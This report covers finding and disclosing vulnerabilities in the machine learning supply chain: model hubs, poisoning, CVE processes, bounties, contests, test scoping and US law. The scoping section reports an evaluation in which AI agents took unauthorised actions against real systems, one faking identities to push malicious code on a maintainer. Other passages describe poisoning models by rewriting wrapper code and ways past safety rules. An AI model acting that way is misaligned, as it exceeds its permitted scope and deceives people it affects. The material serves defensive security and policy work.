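# Finding and Disclosing Vulnerabilities in the Machine Learning Supply Chain

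## The machine learning supply chain and how vulnerability disclosure works

The machine learning supply chain is everything made by others that goes into an AI system: trained models, datasets, software libraries, the programs that train and serve models, and the sites that distribute them. Most organisations start with a model that somebody else trained and run it with software that somebody else wrote, so one mistake or act of sabotage can affect many products. Security researchers who find such problems usually report them through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which they tell the supplier privately, allow time for a fix, and then tell the public. CVD grew up around ordinary software and suits the software in the machine learning supply chain fairly well. It is less suited to the models, because their behaviour comes from training and developers cannot correct it as they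 would a line of code.

### One company's components

A company that wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions might start at Hugging Face, the dominant model hub (a public site where people upload and download models). *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the site holds more than two million models. The company picks an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, which are the numbers that training produced. It downloads a folder containing the model file, which stores the weights. The folder usually also holds configuration files, a tokeniser that cuts text into the pieces the model reads, and a template that wraps each customer's question in fixed instructions. Some folders also include a script for loading the model.

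The company loads all this with an open-source library, which relies on other packages. It then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own past conversations and a public dataset. It might also download an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the original model behaves. Finally, it runs the resulting model on rented machines in a data centre, using an inference server, a program such as vLLM that takes requests and returns the model's answers.

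Two overviews cover most of what can go wrong with these parts: NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of eight countries, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). The table applies them to the company's assistant.

| Component | Who could tamper with it or leave a weakness | Deliberate tampering | Accidental weakness |
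|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | The developer, or anyone who uploads a copy | Code that runs on loading; weights with a hidden trigger | Wrong or unsafe answers to unusual inputs |
| Tokeniser, template, configuration, loading script | The same people | New instructions or code beside untouched weights | A template that lets text run as code |
| Adapter | Anyone on the hub | Changed behaviour, with the original weights intact | Faults carried over from poor training data |
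| Fine-tuning dataset | Its publisher and contributors | Poisoned examples | Bias, wrong labels, private data that the model may later reveal |
| Loading library and its dependencies | Open-source maintainers, or someone who hijacks a release | A malicious version, or a lookalike package with a similar name | Unsafe deserialisation |
| Inference server | Its maintainers | A malicious version | Missing login checks; requests that exhaust memory |
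| Chips, drivers, firmware | Hardware makers | Malicious firmware | Flaws in drivers |
| Hosting company | Its staff, intruders, other customers on shared machines | Theft of data or models | Poor security practice; unclear division of duties |

Deserialisation, in the library's row, means turning a stored file back into objects in a program. In some formats, this can run code hidden in the file.

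An attacker can tamper with a model without breaking into anyone's account. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack in which someone takes a harmless model, rewrites the code and metadata around it without changing the weights, and uploads it all again. A customer who checked that the weights matched the original would find nothing wrong. Defences such as digital signatures mostly protect packages and binary files, and rarely cover templates and configuration.

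Attacks on the software have already done damage. In 2024 attackers exploited a vulnerability to publish malicious versions of the computer-vision package Ultralytics that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) recounts how developers noticed on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, that something was wrong with the published package. Downstream projects, which depended on Ultralytics, then found the miner running in their own applications. These projects included ComfyUI, a popular image-generation tool.

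A company in this position may struggle even to list what it runs. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reviews research that found dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. Nguyen and colleagues had a related difficulty matching models to their source code. There is no standard link between Hugging Face and GitHub, so they searched the documentation of 687,653 active models for web addresses and ended up with 8,972 distinct links between projects on the two sites. Someone who finds a flaw in a model's code may therefore have trouble working out who maintains it.

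### Patching, taking down and reducing

Researchers examine these components for vulnerable tools, malicious models, and flaws in how models behave, each of which needs a different remedy.

A vulnerable tool is made in good faith but contains a mistake. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories (public notices about a vulnerable package) that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mentioned large language models. The most common weakness was code injection (24 cases), in which an attacker's input runs as part of the program, followed by unsafe deserialisation and command injection (22 each). None of the weakness types was specific to language models, partly because GitHub's advisories describe defects in software packages and are unlikely to reveal a problem in a model's weights. The usual remedy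 therefore applies to the software itself. The maintainers correct the code and release a new version, and users install it. One of the advisories was for unsafe deserialisation in vLLM, the kind of server the company in the example runs.

A malicious model does what its author intended, so asking the author for a patch would be pointless. The remedy is for the hub to take the file down and for anyone who loaded it to check their machines. Removing the file doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

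A flaw in a model's behaviour may arise without an attacker causing it, and it may be unclear who is responsible for fixing it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives an example from the centre's own work. The centre, at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed vulnerability reports between researchers and suppliers since 1988. It once issued a notice that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, are vulnerable to inputs crafted to make them give the wrong answer. It then had to work out whom to tell. The inventors of gradient descent could not repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

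Even when a supplier is easy to identify, it can usually only make such behaviour rarer, through measures such as training the model on hostile examples or filtering its inputs and outputs. Nguyen and colleagues sorted 753 developer posts about security into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. They found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution, more so than software problems in the same sample. The posts were public, so a company may have solved some of these problems without announcing it, but the difference still suggests that problems with models and data are harder to fix.

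The symptom does not always show which remedy will work. If the company's assistant starts giving strange answers to certain questions, the cause could be the model's training or the rewritten wrapper code that *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes. If it is the wrapper code, a clean copy of the folder would fix the problem. A vulnerability in a tool can also come to light through the model. Shifat and colleagues cite one in spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to text-processing software, that let an attacker run code through a prompt template. The defect was in the library, so its maintainers could patch it.

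### From report to advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially crafted request lets the sender run any command on the company's inference server. The researcher is the finder, the maintainers of the server software are the supplier (CERT/CC calls them the vendor), and the company is a user. The company is also a supplier, because its customers depend on the assistant.

The finder privately sends the maintainers a report that explains the problem, shows how to reproduce it and estimates the harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes what should happen next in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies. The guide suggests that a supplier reply within a set time, such as two or three business days, and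 keep security reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff might overlook them or accidentally disclose them.

The maintainers then triage the report, which means they check that the problem is real and rank it against their other reports. They write a fix and, ideally, let the finder test it. CISA also advises them to search their code for other mistakes of the same kind. During this period, called an embargo, both sides keep the vulnerability secret. The embargo ends when the maintainers release the fix with an advisory that explains the problem, its severity and what users should do. The finder can publish an account too.

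The company is still exposed at that point. CERT/CC treats deployment, when users install the fix, as a separate phase, and notes that users often lag behind the release.

Sometimes the finder and the supplier need a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC or CISA. A coordinator can help when the finder cannot reach the supplier, when the two disagree, or when many suppliers need to act at once. The last case is common in a supply chain, and it is riskier because every additional party that knows about a vulnerability makes a leak more likely.

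### Identifiers, severity scores and the public database

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns public identifiers, called CVE IDs, to individual vulnerabilities so that everyone involved in a disclosure can be sure they are discussing the same problem. Each ID contains a year and a number, as in CVE-2020-29380, and has a short record that names an affected product and the type of weakness. A vulnerability can have an ID even if no fix exists.

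CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs. Many are suppliers that cover their own products, while others are research firms, national response teams or bug bounty companies, which pay outsiders for valid reports. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an ID. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond for 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the problem qualifies and, if so, tells another CNA to assign the ID. The rules also forbid CNAs to decide a case solely on the type of technology, so a vulnerability in an AI product can get an ID like any other. However, what counts as a vulnerability in a model is disputed.

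Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same code share a single CVE ID. The company in the example might therefore never see its own product named in a CVE record, so it has to know that the assistant contains the affected library.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. CISA describes its purpose as estimating a vulnerability's technical impact and the likelihood that someone will exploit it. *Security Bulletin 10 June 2026* (2026), from Singapore's national response team, SingCERT, uses the standard version 3 bands: 9.0 and above is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium and 0.1 to 3.9 low. The base score is the same for every user, so it doesn't reflect whether a particular company has put the vulnerable server on the open internet or kept it on an internal network.

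The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects CVE records and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. Until recently NIST aimed to do this for every record. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 it would add details only to records that meet certain criteria. SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* reported that NIST gives priority to vulnerabilities that CISA lists as known to be exploited and to those in critical software. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. Users of a little-known machine learning library may now have only the information that the CNA provided.

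### Why reports come with a deadline

Private reporting and the deadline were not always normal practice. In 2000 security specialists were still arguing over whether to keep flaws secret or publish them immediately. Supporters of secrecy pointed out that published details taught unskilled attackers what to do, while supporters of publication replied that some suppliers would not fix a problem until someone proved in public that it was real. Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, reported both arguments and the case of a researcher who had given Microsoft 24 hours' notice before publicising a flaw in its browser.

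Compromises appeared that same year. In June a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, which the University of Fribourg describes as the first known attempt to formalise how a finder should deal with a supplier. In October *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that CERT/CC would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. The deadline gave suppliers time to work on a fix and assured finders that the vulnerability would not stay secret indefinitely. CERT/CC still uses 45 days. According to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), the usual deadline elsewhere is 90 days.

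Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, also uses the 90-day deadline. If the supplier releases a fix within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If not, it publishes at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if a fix is imminent. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had previously let suppliers set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some vulnerabilities were never fixed. Attackers were finding many of the same vulnerabilities on their own, so secrecy protected users less than it seemed to.

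By July 2025 Project Zero had set a deadline on 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published 95 of them without a patch, so suppliers fixed 95.5% in time. That is a strong record, but it has no comparison group, and Project Zero acknowledges that some suppliers put its reports ahead of other people's. An unknown researcher who writes to the two volunteers behind a small machine learning library should not expect the same response. The arrangement also depends on the supplier being able to produce a fix. Keeping quiet about a malicious model for 90 days would mainly give more people time to download it, and a developer may not be able to train a bad behaviour out of a model by any fixed date.

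In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing much sooner that it has reported a vulnerability (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of sending a report, the team publishes the supplier's name, the product and the date the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details. It hopes this will help suppliers further down the chain, who have to pass a fix on to their own users. For example, a company that had built its assistant on the product would know roughly when to expect an urgent update.

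## Who does the research and who pays for it

The main ways for a company to get this research done are to employ its own red team, hire a consultancy, offer a bug bounty, benefit from a hacking contest, or rely on a security vendor that publishes its findings and sells tools to detect vulnerabilities. Each option draws researchers to different parts of the supply chain, largely because of who pays and what they pay for.

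| Option | Who pays | Who controls the finding | What it rewards | What it tends to neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house red team | The company | The company | Protecting the company's own systems | Other users of the same components |
| Consultancy | The client | Usually the client, by contract | Careful work within an agreed scope | Anything outside the scope, and later versions |
| Bug bounty | The supplier or a sponsor | The supplier or the bounty platform, until publication | Valid reports of serious vulnerabilities | Slow work that may find nothing |
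| Contest | The organiser and its sponsors | The organiser, which passes it to the supplier | Working attacks on popular products | Small libraries and model behaviour |
| Security vendor | The vendor, out of product sales | The vendor | Findings that improve or advertise its products | Problems its products cannot detect |

### Salaried teams and hired reviewers

An in-house red team can read private code and start testing before a product's release. The company pays the team whether or not it finds anything, and the findings stay inside the company by default. If the red team at the company with the customer-service assistant discovered a vulnerability in the open-source inference server, the company could block the dangerous requests on its own network and tell nobody, which would leave every other user of the server exposed.

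Consultancies usually charge for their staff's time, so they get paid even if they find little. This makes them a good choice for checking something that people hope is safe. For example, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reviewed safetensors, a file format designed to store a model's weights without any code. It reported ten problems, none of high severity. The most notable was that the software did not check a file's header carefully enough against the data that followed. An attacker could therefore add other material to a valid file, and two programs might read the same file as two different things.

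A bug bounty hunter would have earned little from that result, but it was useful to anyone deciding whether to adopt the format. The report is public, although clients can choose to keep such reviews private. It covers only the code as it stood in 2023.

### Bounties and contest prizes

Bounty programmes pay only for valid reports, so researchers earn nothing for weeks that turn up nothing. The rewards for AI software have been modest. In June 2026 the *Select your report type* page of Huntr, a bounty platform that specialised in AI, offered up to $3,000 for a vulnerability involving a model file and up to $1,500 for one in open-source code. Huntr's *New top bounty* set a lower maximum of $1,500 for pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, probably because pickle is already well known to be able to run code on loading.

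Contests pay much more for a single successful attack. The best known is Pwn2Own, which the Zero Day Initiative runs for TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. Contestants prepare attacks on fully updated products and demonstrate them live. The organiser then gives the details to the suppliers, with the usual 90-day deadline. Suppliers can also pay to draw researchers to their own products. Amazon Web Services co-sponsored the May 2026 contest in Berlin, raising the prizes for attacks on Firecracker, its software for isolating programs from one another.

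AI became a Pwn2Own category in 2025, and the organiser split it into four for the 2026 Berlin contest: databases, coding agents, software for running models locally, and Nvidia products. The table gives the full prize for a successful attack on each of several targets, with two ordinary products for comparison. The Berlin figures are payments reported by Childs (2026) in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* and by TrendAI. The figures for the October contest in Ireland are prizes offered, taken from Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026).

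| Target | What it is | Full prize | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | Software that lets isolated programs use Nvidia chips | $50,000 | Berlin |
| LiteLLM | A gateway that passes requests to many different models | $40,000 | Both |
| OpenAI Codex | A coding agent | $40,000 | Both |
| LM Studio | A program for running models on a personal computer | $40,000 | Berlin |
| Nvidia Dynamo | Software for serving models across many machines | $40,000 | Ireland |
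| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | A database with AI features | $40,000 | Ireland |
| Chroma | A database for AI search | $20,000 | Both |
| Nvidia Megatron Bridge | A tool for converting models between formats | $20,000 | Berlin |
| Microsoft Exchange | An email server | $200,000 | Berlin |
| Google Pixel 10, attacked remotely | A phone | $300,000 | Ireland |

Later successes against the same target can earn less. In Berlin, the second and third teams to break Megatron Bridge received $10,000 each. A team that attacked LiteLLM using known vulnerabilities received $8,000. Even so, contestants won $268,000 of the first day's $523,000 by attacking AI targets. AI targets were less prominent in Ireland. Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, put the total there at $1,262,000 for 98 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10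 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, reported that attacks on one phone model earned almost half of it.

The rules of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 steer contestants towards new software flaws. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) excludes attacks on coding agents that only get the model to ignore its safety rules without crossing a security boundary. For Megatron Bridge, it also excludes attacks through pickle files and attacks that require the user to switch on "trust_remote_code", which allows code that comes with a downloaded model to run. Those dangers are familiar, so the organiser would learn little by paying for them again. But they remain a risk to people who load models from strangers, and a contest with these rules gives nobody a reason to work on them.

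Contests also have limited room. Pwn2Own Berlin was the first in the contest's history to fill up, and TrendAI found that most of the contestants it spoke to had used AI agents to develop their attacks. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) announced a cap of 80 entries for the Ireland contest. Entrants also needed to have earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative, except for up to ten newcomers. A researcher who had spent years reporting vulnerabilities in small machine learning libraries might not have qualified.

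### Huntr's two sales and its change of course

Adam Nygate founded Huntr in 2020 as a bounty platform for open-source software of all kinds. According to Protect AI, a Seattle company that sold security tools for machine learning, Huntr had a network of more than ten thousand researchers and by 2022 was the world's fifth-largest CVE Numbering Authority. Protect AI bought Huntr in 2023 and relaunched it only for AI and machine learning software, arguing that the security of this software was underfunded. The first contest after the relaunch offered $50,000 and focused on Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models.

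Huntr did a lot of work that small projects find hard to do themselves. Under Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, a researcher submitted a private report and Huntr invited the project's maintainers to judge it. If they did not respond, Huntr's staff judged it within 45 days. Huntr paid the researcher for a valid report and paid whoever wrote the fix, usually the maintainer. Huntr queued reports for publication after 90 days, though maintainers could ask for longer.

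Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, acquired Huntr in July 2025. Less than a year later, Huntr announced that it would replace its open-source programme with contests. It stopped accepting open-source reports on 30 June 2026 and set 31 July as the last day for processing those it had. Any reports still unprocessed would stay private, and their finders would receive no bounty. A report submitted on 30 June had 31 days to complete a process that could take 45. Finders could still contact the maintainers themselves, but if they gave up, the vulnerability might stay secret and unfixed. Under the old rules, it would normally have become public after 90 days.

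Huntr said that a major reason for the change was to relieve open-source maintainers of the burden of triaging reports. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, had found that burden too great. It said in *huntr.com discontinued* that it would no longer accept reports through Huntr because their number had "exploded" while their quality had "imploded". Many appeared to be careless work done with AI. The foundation had told Huntr about its decision and received no response.

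The new contests make less work for maintainers because contestants don't attack the maintainers' code. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* describes sandboxed AI agents, such as a stock brokerage assistant or a medical triage bot, that contestants try to trick into forbidden actions. Software checks each attempt, and prizes depend on a contestant's final rank. This should be faster than a bounty and lead to fewer disputes. But Huntr built the agents, so a successful attack doesn't lead directly to a fix in a library that other people use. Researchers may still learn techniques that apply elsewhere.

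Huntr kept its programme for vulnerabilities in model file formats. It plans to eventually turn this into a contest, but has promised to process all pending reports first. It advised maintainers to switch to a service such as GitHub Security Advisories, which lets them receive reports privately but does not pay the finders. The closure removed a large source of public information. Palo Alto Networks' *Get to know Adam Nygate* describes Huntr as one of the ten largest contributors to the National Vulnerability Database since 2022.

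### What happened to the vulnerabilities it paid for

The best evidence on what Huntr's bounties achieved is *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025), a preliminary study from the University of California, Irvine. Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 public reports from Huntr. For AI projects, they took up to the 100 most recent reports on each project from September 2023 to February 2025. For comparison, they used reports on other open-source projects from September 2021 to September 2023, before Huntr specialised in AI.

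Maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the vulnerabilities in AI projects, compared with 99.7% of those in other projects. Reports about AI projects also took longer to review, at 85.7 days on average, and a larger share of them were only informative or not applicable. Ayala and Garcia suggest that vulnerabilities in AI software are more complex and harder to patch.

The types of vulnerability only weakly support that explanation. The most common was path traversal (11.3%), in which an attacker tricks a program into reaching files outside the intended folder, followed by poor access control (7.6%). Both are familiar mistakes with known fixes, although applying those fixes in a fast-changing project may still take time.

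Differences between the two periods could account for part of the gap. Maintainers had more time to deal with the older reports before Ayala and Garcia collected them. Huntr's owner and focus had also changed. Under its later rules, Huntr normally published a report after 90 days even if nobody had fixed the problem. If the earlier programme usually waited for a fix before publishing, almost all of its public reports would describe fixed vulnerabilities, however many others remained open in private. About 81.5% of the AI reports had review times between one and three months, which could partly reflect the 90-day rule rather than how quickly maintainers worked.

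The study shows that a bounty can produce a valid report but no fix, even when the platform offers to pay for both. About half of the AI vulnerabilities were public and unfixed, which leaves users worse off than before the report if attackers read it. Many users would also have had no warning, because 44.4% of the vulnerabilities with CVE IDs were missing from the National Vulnerability Database. Ayala and Garcia attribute this partly to NIST's backlog in 2024.

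They rated 72.2% of the AI vulnerabilities high or critical, compared with 24.6% of all entries in the national database for 2022. The reports are a poor guide to how dangerous AI software is on average, because bounties attract researchers to serious vulnerabilities and Huntr usually marked reports without a clear practical impact as "informative".

### Research teams under larger owners

Palo Alto Networks acquired both Huntr and a model scanner when it bought Protect AI. Cisco made a similar deal in 2024 when it bought Robust Intelligence, which tested and protected AI models, and Check Point agreed in 2025 to buy Lakera, which made defences for AI applications. A larger owner can give a research team more money and more customers. It can also redirect the team towards work that supports its main product, as the changes at Huntr suggest.

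In the largest deal, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the hub where people get the models. Huang (2026) announced the agreement in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* in September 2026, when the hub held more than three million models. The sale has not gone through, and on 4 December 2026 EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that it still needed regulators' approval.

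If they approve it, Nvidia will own Hugging Face, which decides how to scan, label and remove models uploaded to its site. Nvidia is also the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models. Someone who found a dangerous file in an Nvidia model would then be dealing with the same company as supplier and host. This could make the response faster, but it would also give the company a reason to play the problem down. Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. He did not explain how it would handle security reports about Nvidia's own models.

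### When the finder sells the remedy

A security vendor that discovers a vulnerability can sell protection against it, so it has a financial reason to make the danger sound large. TrendAI's account of the Berlin contest gives some cause for caution. TrendAI wrote that every successful attack on an AI product worked because the product trusted input from an outside tool or protocol, and it recommended its own monitoring product as protection. Yet the successful attack on Chroma used an integer overflow (a number too large for the space reserved for it) and a race condition (an error in the timing of operations), neither of which obviously fits that explanation. TrendAI also acknowledged that its staff had not seen every attempt.

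A company that sells protection against vulnerabilities can affect who is protected first. By 19 May, five days after the Berlin contest began, TrendAI had given its paying customers nine network filters against vulnerabilities from the contest. Four of these covered LiteLLM, and all came before the suppliers' patches. The filters made TrendAI's customers safer, while everyone else had to wait for the patches, which made a subscription more valuable. TrendAI was not delaying the patches.

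A vendor can also shape what researchers look for. Huntr did not accept reports about Protect AI's own products, which had a separate disclosure policy. Huntr told researchers in *Pivoting Archive Slip Bugs into High-Value AI/ML Bounties* that ways of getting a harmful model past its scanners were worth more than ways of crashing a program with oversized data. Reports of scanner bypasses help a vendor improve its scanner and can protect the people who use it, but they are less useful to maintainers who want to know what is wrong with their code.

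Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* advertises a licensed scanner that draws on more than 16,000 Huntr researchers to find problems "missed by traditional databases". That advantage would shrink if every finding went promptly into a public database. Huntr's terms for model file reports promised neither a CVE ID nor a publication date, saying the programme was still being tested. This does not prove that anyone withheld a finding to help sales, and some of the information is available to others. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, Hugging Face users could read detailed reports in the company's database.

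Defenders of this arrangement can reply that much of the work would otherwise go unfunded. Protect AI, for example, has a partnership with Hugging Face, whose *Hub documentation* says that Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks files in public repositories and that reports from Huntr's researchers help improve it. By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on the site, and people who had never bought anything from the company could see the warnings.

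The reply is stronger because other bounties have recently closed. Node.js, a widely used open-source project run by volunteers, had paid researchers since 2016 from a pool of donations called the Internet Bug Bounty. When the pool stopped paying, the project had no budget to replace it. The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl announced the end of their bounty in January 2026, and in *curl security moves again* (2026) they confirmed that they still paid no bounties but continued to accept reports. Wealthy sponsors may also withdraw. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI's role in bug reports, cites a news article reporting that Google halted its open-source bounty in October 2026 amid a surge of AI-generated spam.

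But vendor money is not a dependable substitute. Palo Alto Networks kept the Huntr programme that supplies its model scanner and closed the one that paid people to find and fix vulnerabilities in other people's code. The projects that lost the bounties had no say in the decision. The burden on maintainers may fully explain it, since reports about file formats can often go to Huntr with less involvement from them.

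A vendor's research can include a sales pitch, but a vulnerability that other people can reproduce is real regardless of who paid for the work. It is harder to check a vendor's claim about how common a problem is, particularly when the count comes from the vendor's own scanner.

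## Setting the scope and getting permission to test

A scope is a written statement of what testers may examine, how they may do it and when they must stop. For paid work, it is usually part of the contract. A supplier with a bug bounty publishes its scope. With a written scope, the owner knows what to expect and the testers can show that they had permission. How much permission they need depends mostly on whose computers they use.

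### Local copies and hosted systems

A researcher who downloads an open-source library and attacks it on a personal laptop needs little permission, because the licence already allows people to run and study the software and the only computer at risk is the researcher's own. Much the same applies to open-weight models, although some licences restrict use of the weights. The researcher's main responsibility is to contain the test. A malicious model file can damage the machine that loads it, so that machine should hold no passwords or private files and have no connection to other systems.

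A hosted model runs on somebody else's computers, often alongside other customers' work. A request designed to exhaust memory could cut those customers off, and a successful break-in could expose their conversations. Testing may also breach the terms of service. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, could cover much ordinary testing.

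Strangers may download whatever a tester uploads to a model hub. A tester checking whether the hub's scanner catches dangerous files should ask the hub for permission first, use a file whose hidden code is harmless, and delete the file afterwards.

Researchers can often avoid these problems by testing a local copy. If a hosted service runs on open-source software such as vLLM, a copy on the researcher's own machine will have most of the same vulnerabilities. Researchers still need to test the hosted service for flaws in what the copy lacks, such as the provider's settings and the separation between customers.

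### A scope for the customer-service assistant

Suppose the company with the customer-service assistant hires outside testers to examine its open-weight model, the library that loads it and the inference service on rented machines. The table shows a possible scope, with made-up limits.

| Item | Model and loader, on an isolated company machine | Inference service, on rented machines |
|---|---|---|
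| Assets | The model folder and library version that the company uses, identified by checksums (short fingerprints of the files) | A test copy of the service at one named address; the live service, the provider's own systems and other customers are out of scope |
| Attacker assumed | Someone who can upload a model to a hub but has no access to the company's network | A member of the public with an ordinary customer account |
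| Permitted methods | Reading and changing code, crafted model files, automated tests, any prompt | Crafted requests and prompts, up to 60 a minute; no flooding, no deceiving staff, no AI agents without written approval |
| Data handling | Invented customer records only | Invented records only; if real data appears, testers note its location and copy nothing |
| Stopping rules | Stop if the machine tries to make an unexpected connection | Stop on reaching another customer's data or the provider's systems, or if response times double |
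| Emergency contact | The company's head of security, by phone | The same person and the provider's security desk, at any hour |

The company can give permission to test its own model and account, but the machines belong to the hosting provider. The company also needs the provider's written consent, unless the provider's published rules let customers run such tests. Otherwise the provider could complain about the testers even if they kept to their contract.

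Which findings matter depends on what access the attacker is assumed to have. If the attacker can already change any file on the company's server, a model file that runs code gives them little they didn't have. If they can only upload a model to a hub, the same file could give them access to the company's systems. A test for bias may involve no attacker, in which case the scope should describe ordinary customers asking ordinary questions.

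Testers should ask whether automated testing is allowed, even if the scope doesn't mention it. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an automated testing tool, looked at 590 programmes on HackerOne, a large bug bounty platform. It warns that an AI tester now has to follow a written conduct policy as well as find vulnerabilities.

The data rule follows the common principle that testers should do no more than they need to prove a flaw exists. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which limits researchers to actions "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists and bars them from removing or deleting data. A tester who gets into the assistant's database might read one invented record and stop.

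An incident in July 2026 shows why stopping rules need someone available to enforce them. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real systems, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent created fake identities and tried to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The attempts failed, but *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported that containment took about an hour. After other escapes, Anthropic began requiring outside testers of some unreleased models to use a sealed environment with no internet access by default. The company in the example could do the same for its local tests and, for its hosted tests, block every address except the one in scope.

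### US computer-misuse law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access allowed. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the person was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. *9-48.000*, a section of the department's manual for prosecutors, defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and must use the results mainly to make the kind of product or service tested, or its users, safer.

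This definition may not cover a researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, since that isn't obviously a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". But under another part of the policy, prosecutors may not bring a case for exceeding authorised access solely because someone broke the terms of a service open to the public. A researcher who tests a public chatbot for bias or harmful output through their own account is therefore unlikely to face federal charges under the CFAA, even if the terms forbid the questions. This protection wouldn't cover getting into another customer's account, which the researcher never had permission to access.

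That protection can end quickly, because the department treats the permission as withdrawn once the company sends a clear written demand to stop and the researcher receives and understands it. The policy gives researchers no right they could enforce in court, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. In August 2026 a White House memorandum authorised approved private companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, but *Policy Pulse* noted that the memorandum contained no safe harbour for good-faith research.

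Using an AI agent doesn't remove the tester's responsibility. In August 2026 a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, had itself accessed Amazon's servers under the CFAA. The court reasoned that when a user directs an agent to a site, the user accesses it. The court left Amazon's claims under contract law open.

Tests that reach computers or people in other countries may also fall under those countries' laws. A proposed British legal defence for researchers would cover only scanning, and only about 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals, according to an analysis *Policy Pulse* reported in June 2026.

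### The refused copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The government considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers sought another exemption for work on the "trustworthiness" of AI, including bias and harmful output. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) supported one not limited to security or safety.

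The government refused the exemption, even though its own telecommunications agency had supported it. Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, explained that the harms "arise from third-party control of online platforms", according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. In other words, an AI company can close a researcher's account without relying on section 1201, so an exemption from that section would not restore the account.

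The Copyright Office's reasoning helped researchers by saying that several common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. These include prompting a model to get past its safety rules, evading request limits, and opening a new account after a ban. However, someone who breaks encryption to study a model's bias still lacks the exemption available to a security researcher.

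A technique that is safe under one law may be risky under another. For example, opening a new account after a ban may be acceptable under section 1201, but if the company has also told the researcher in writing to stay away, prosecutors could treat the new account as unauthorised access under the CFAA.

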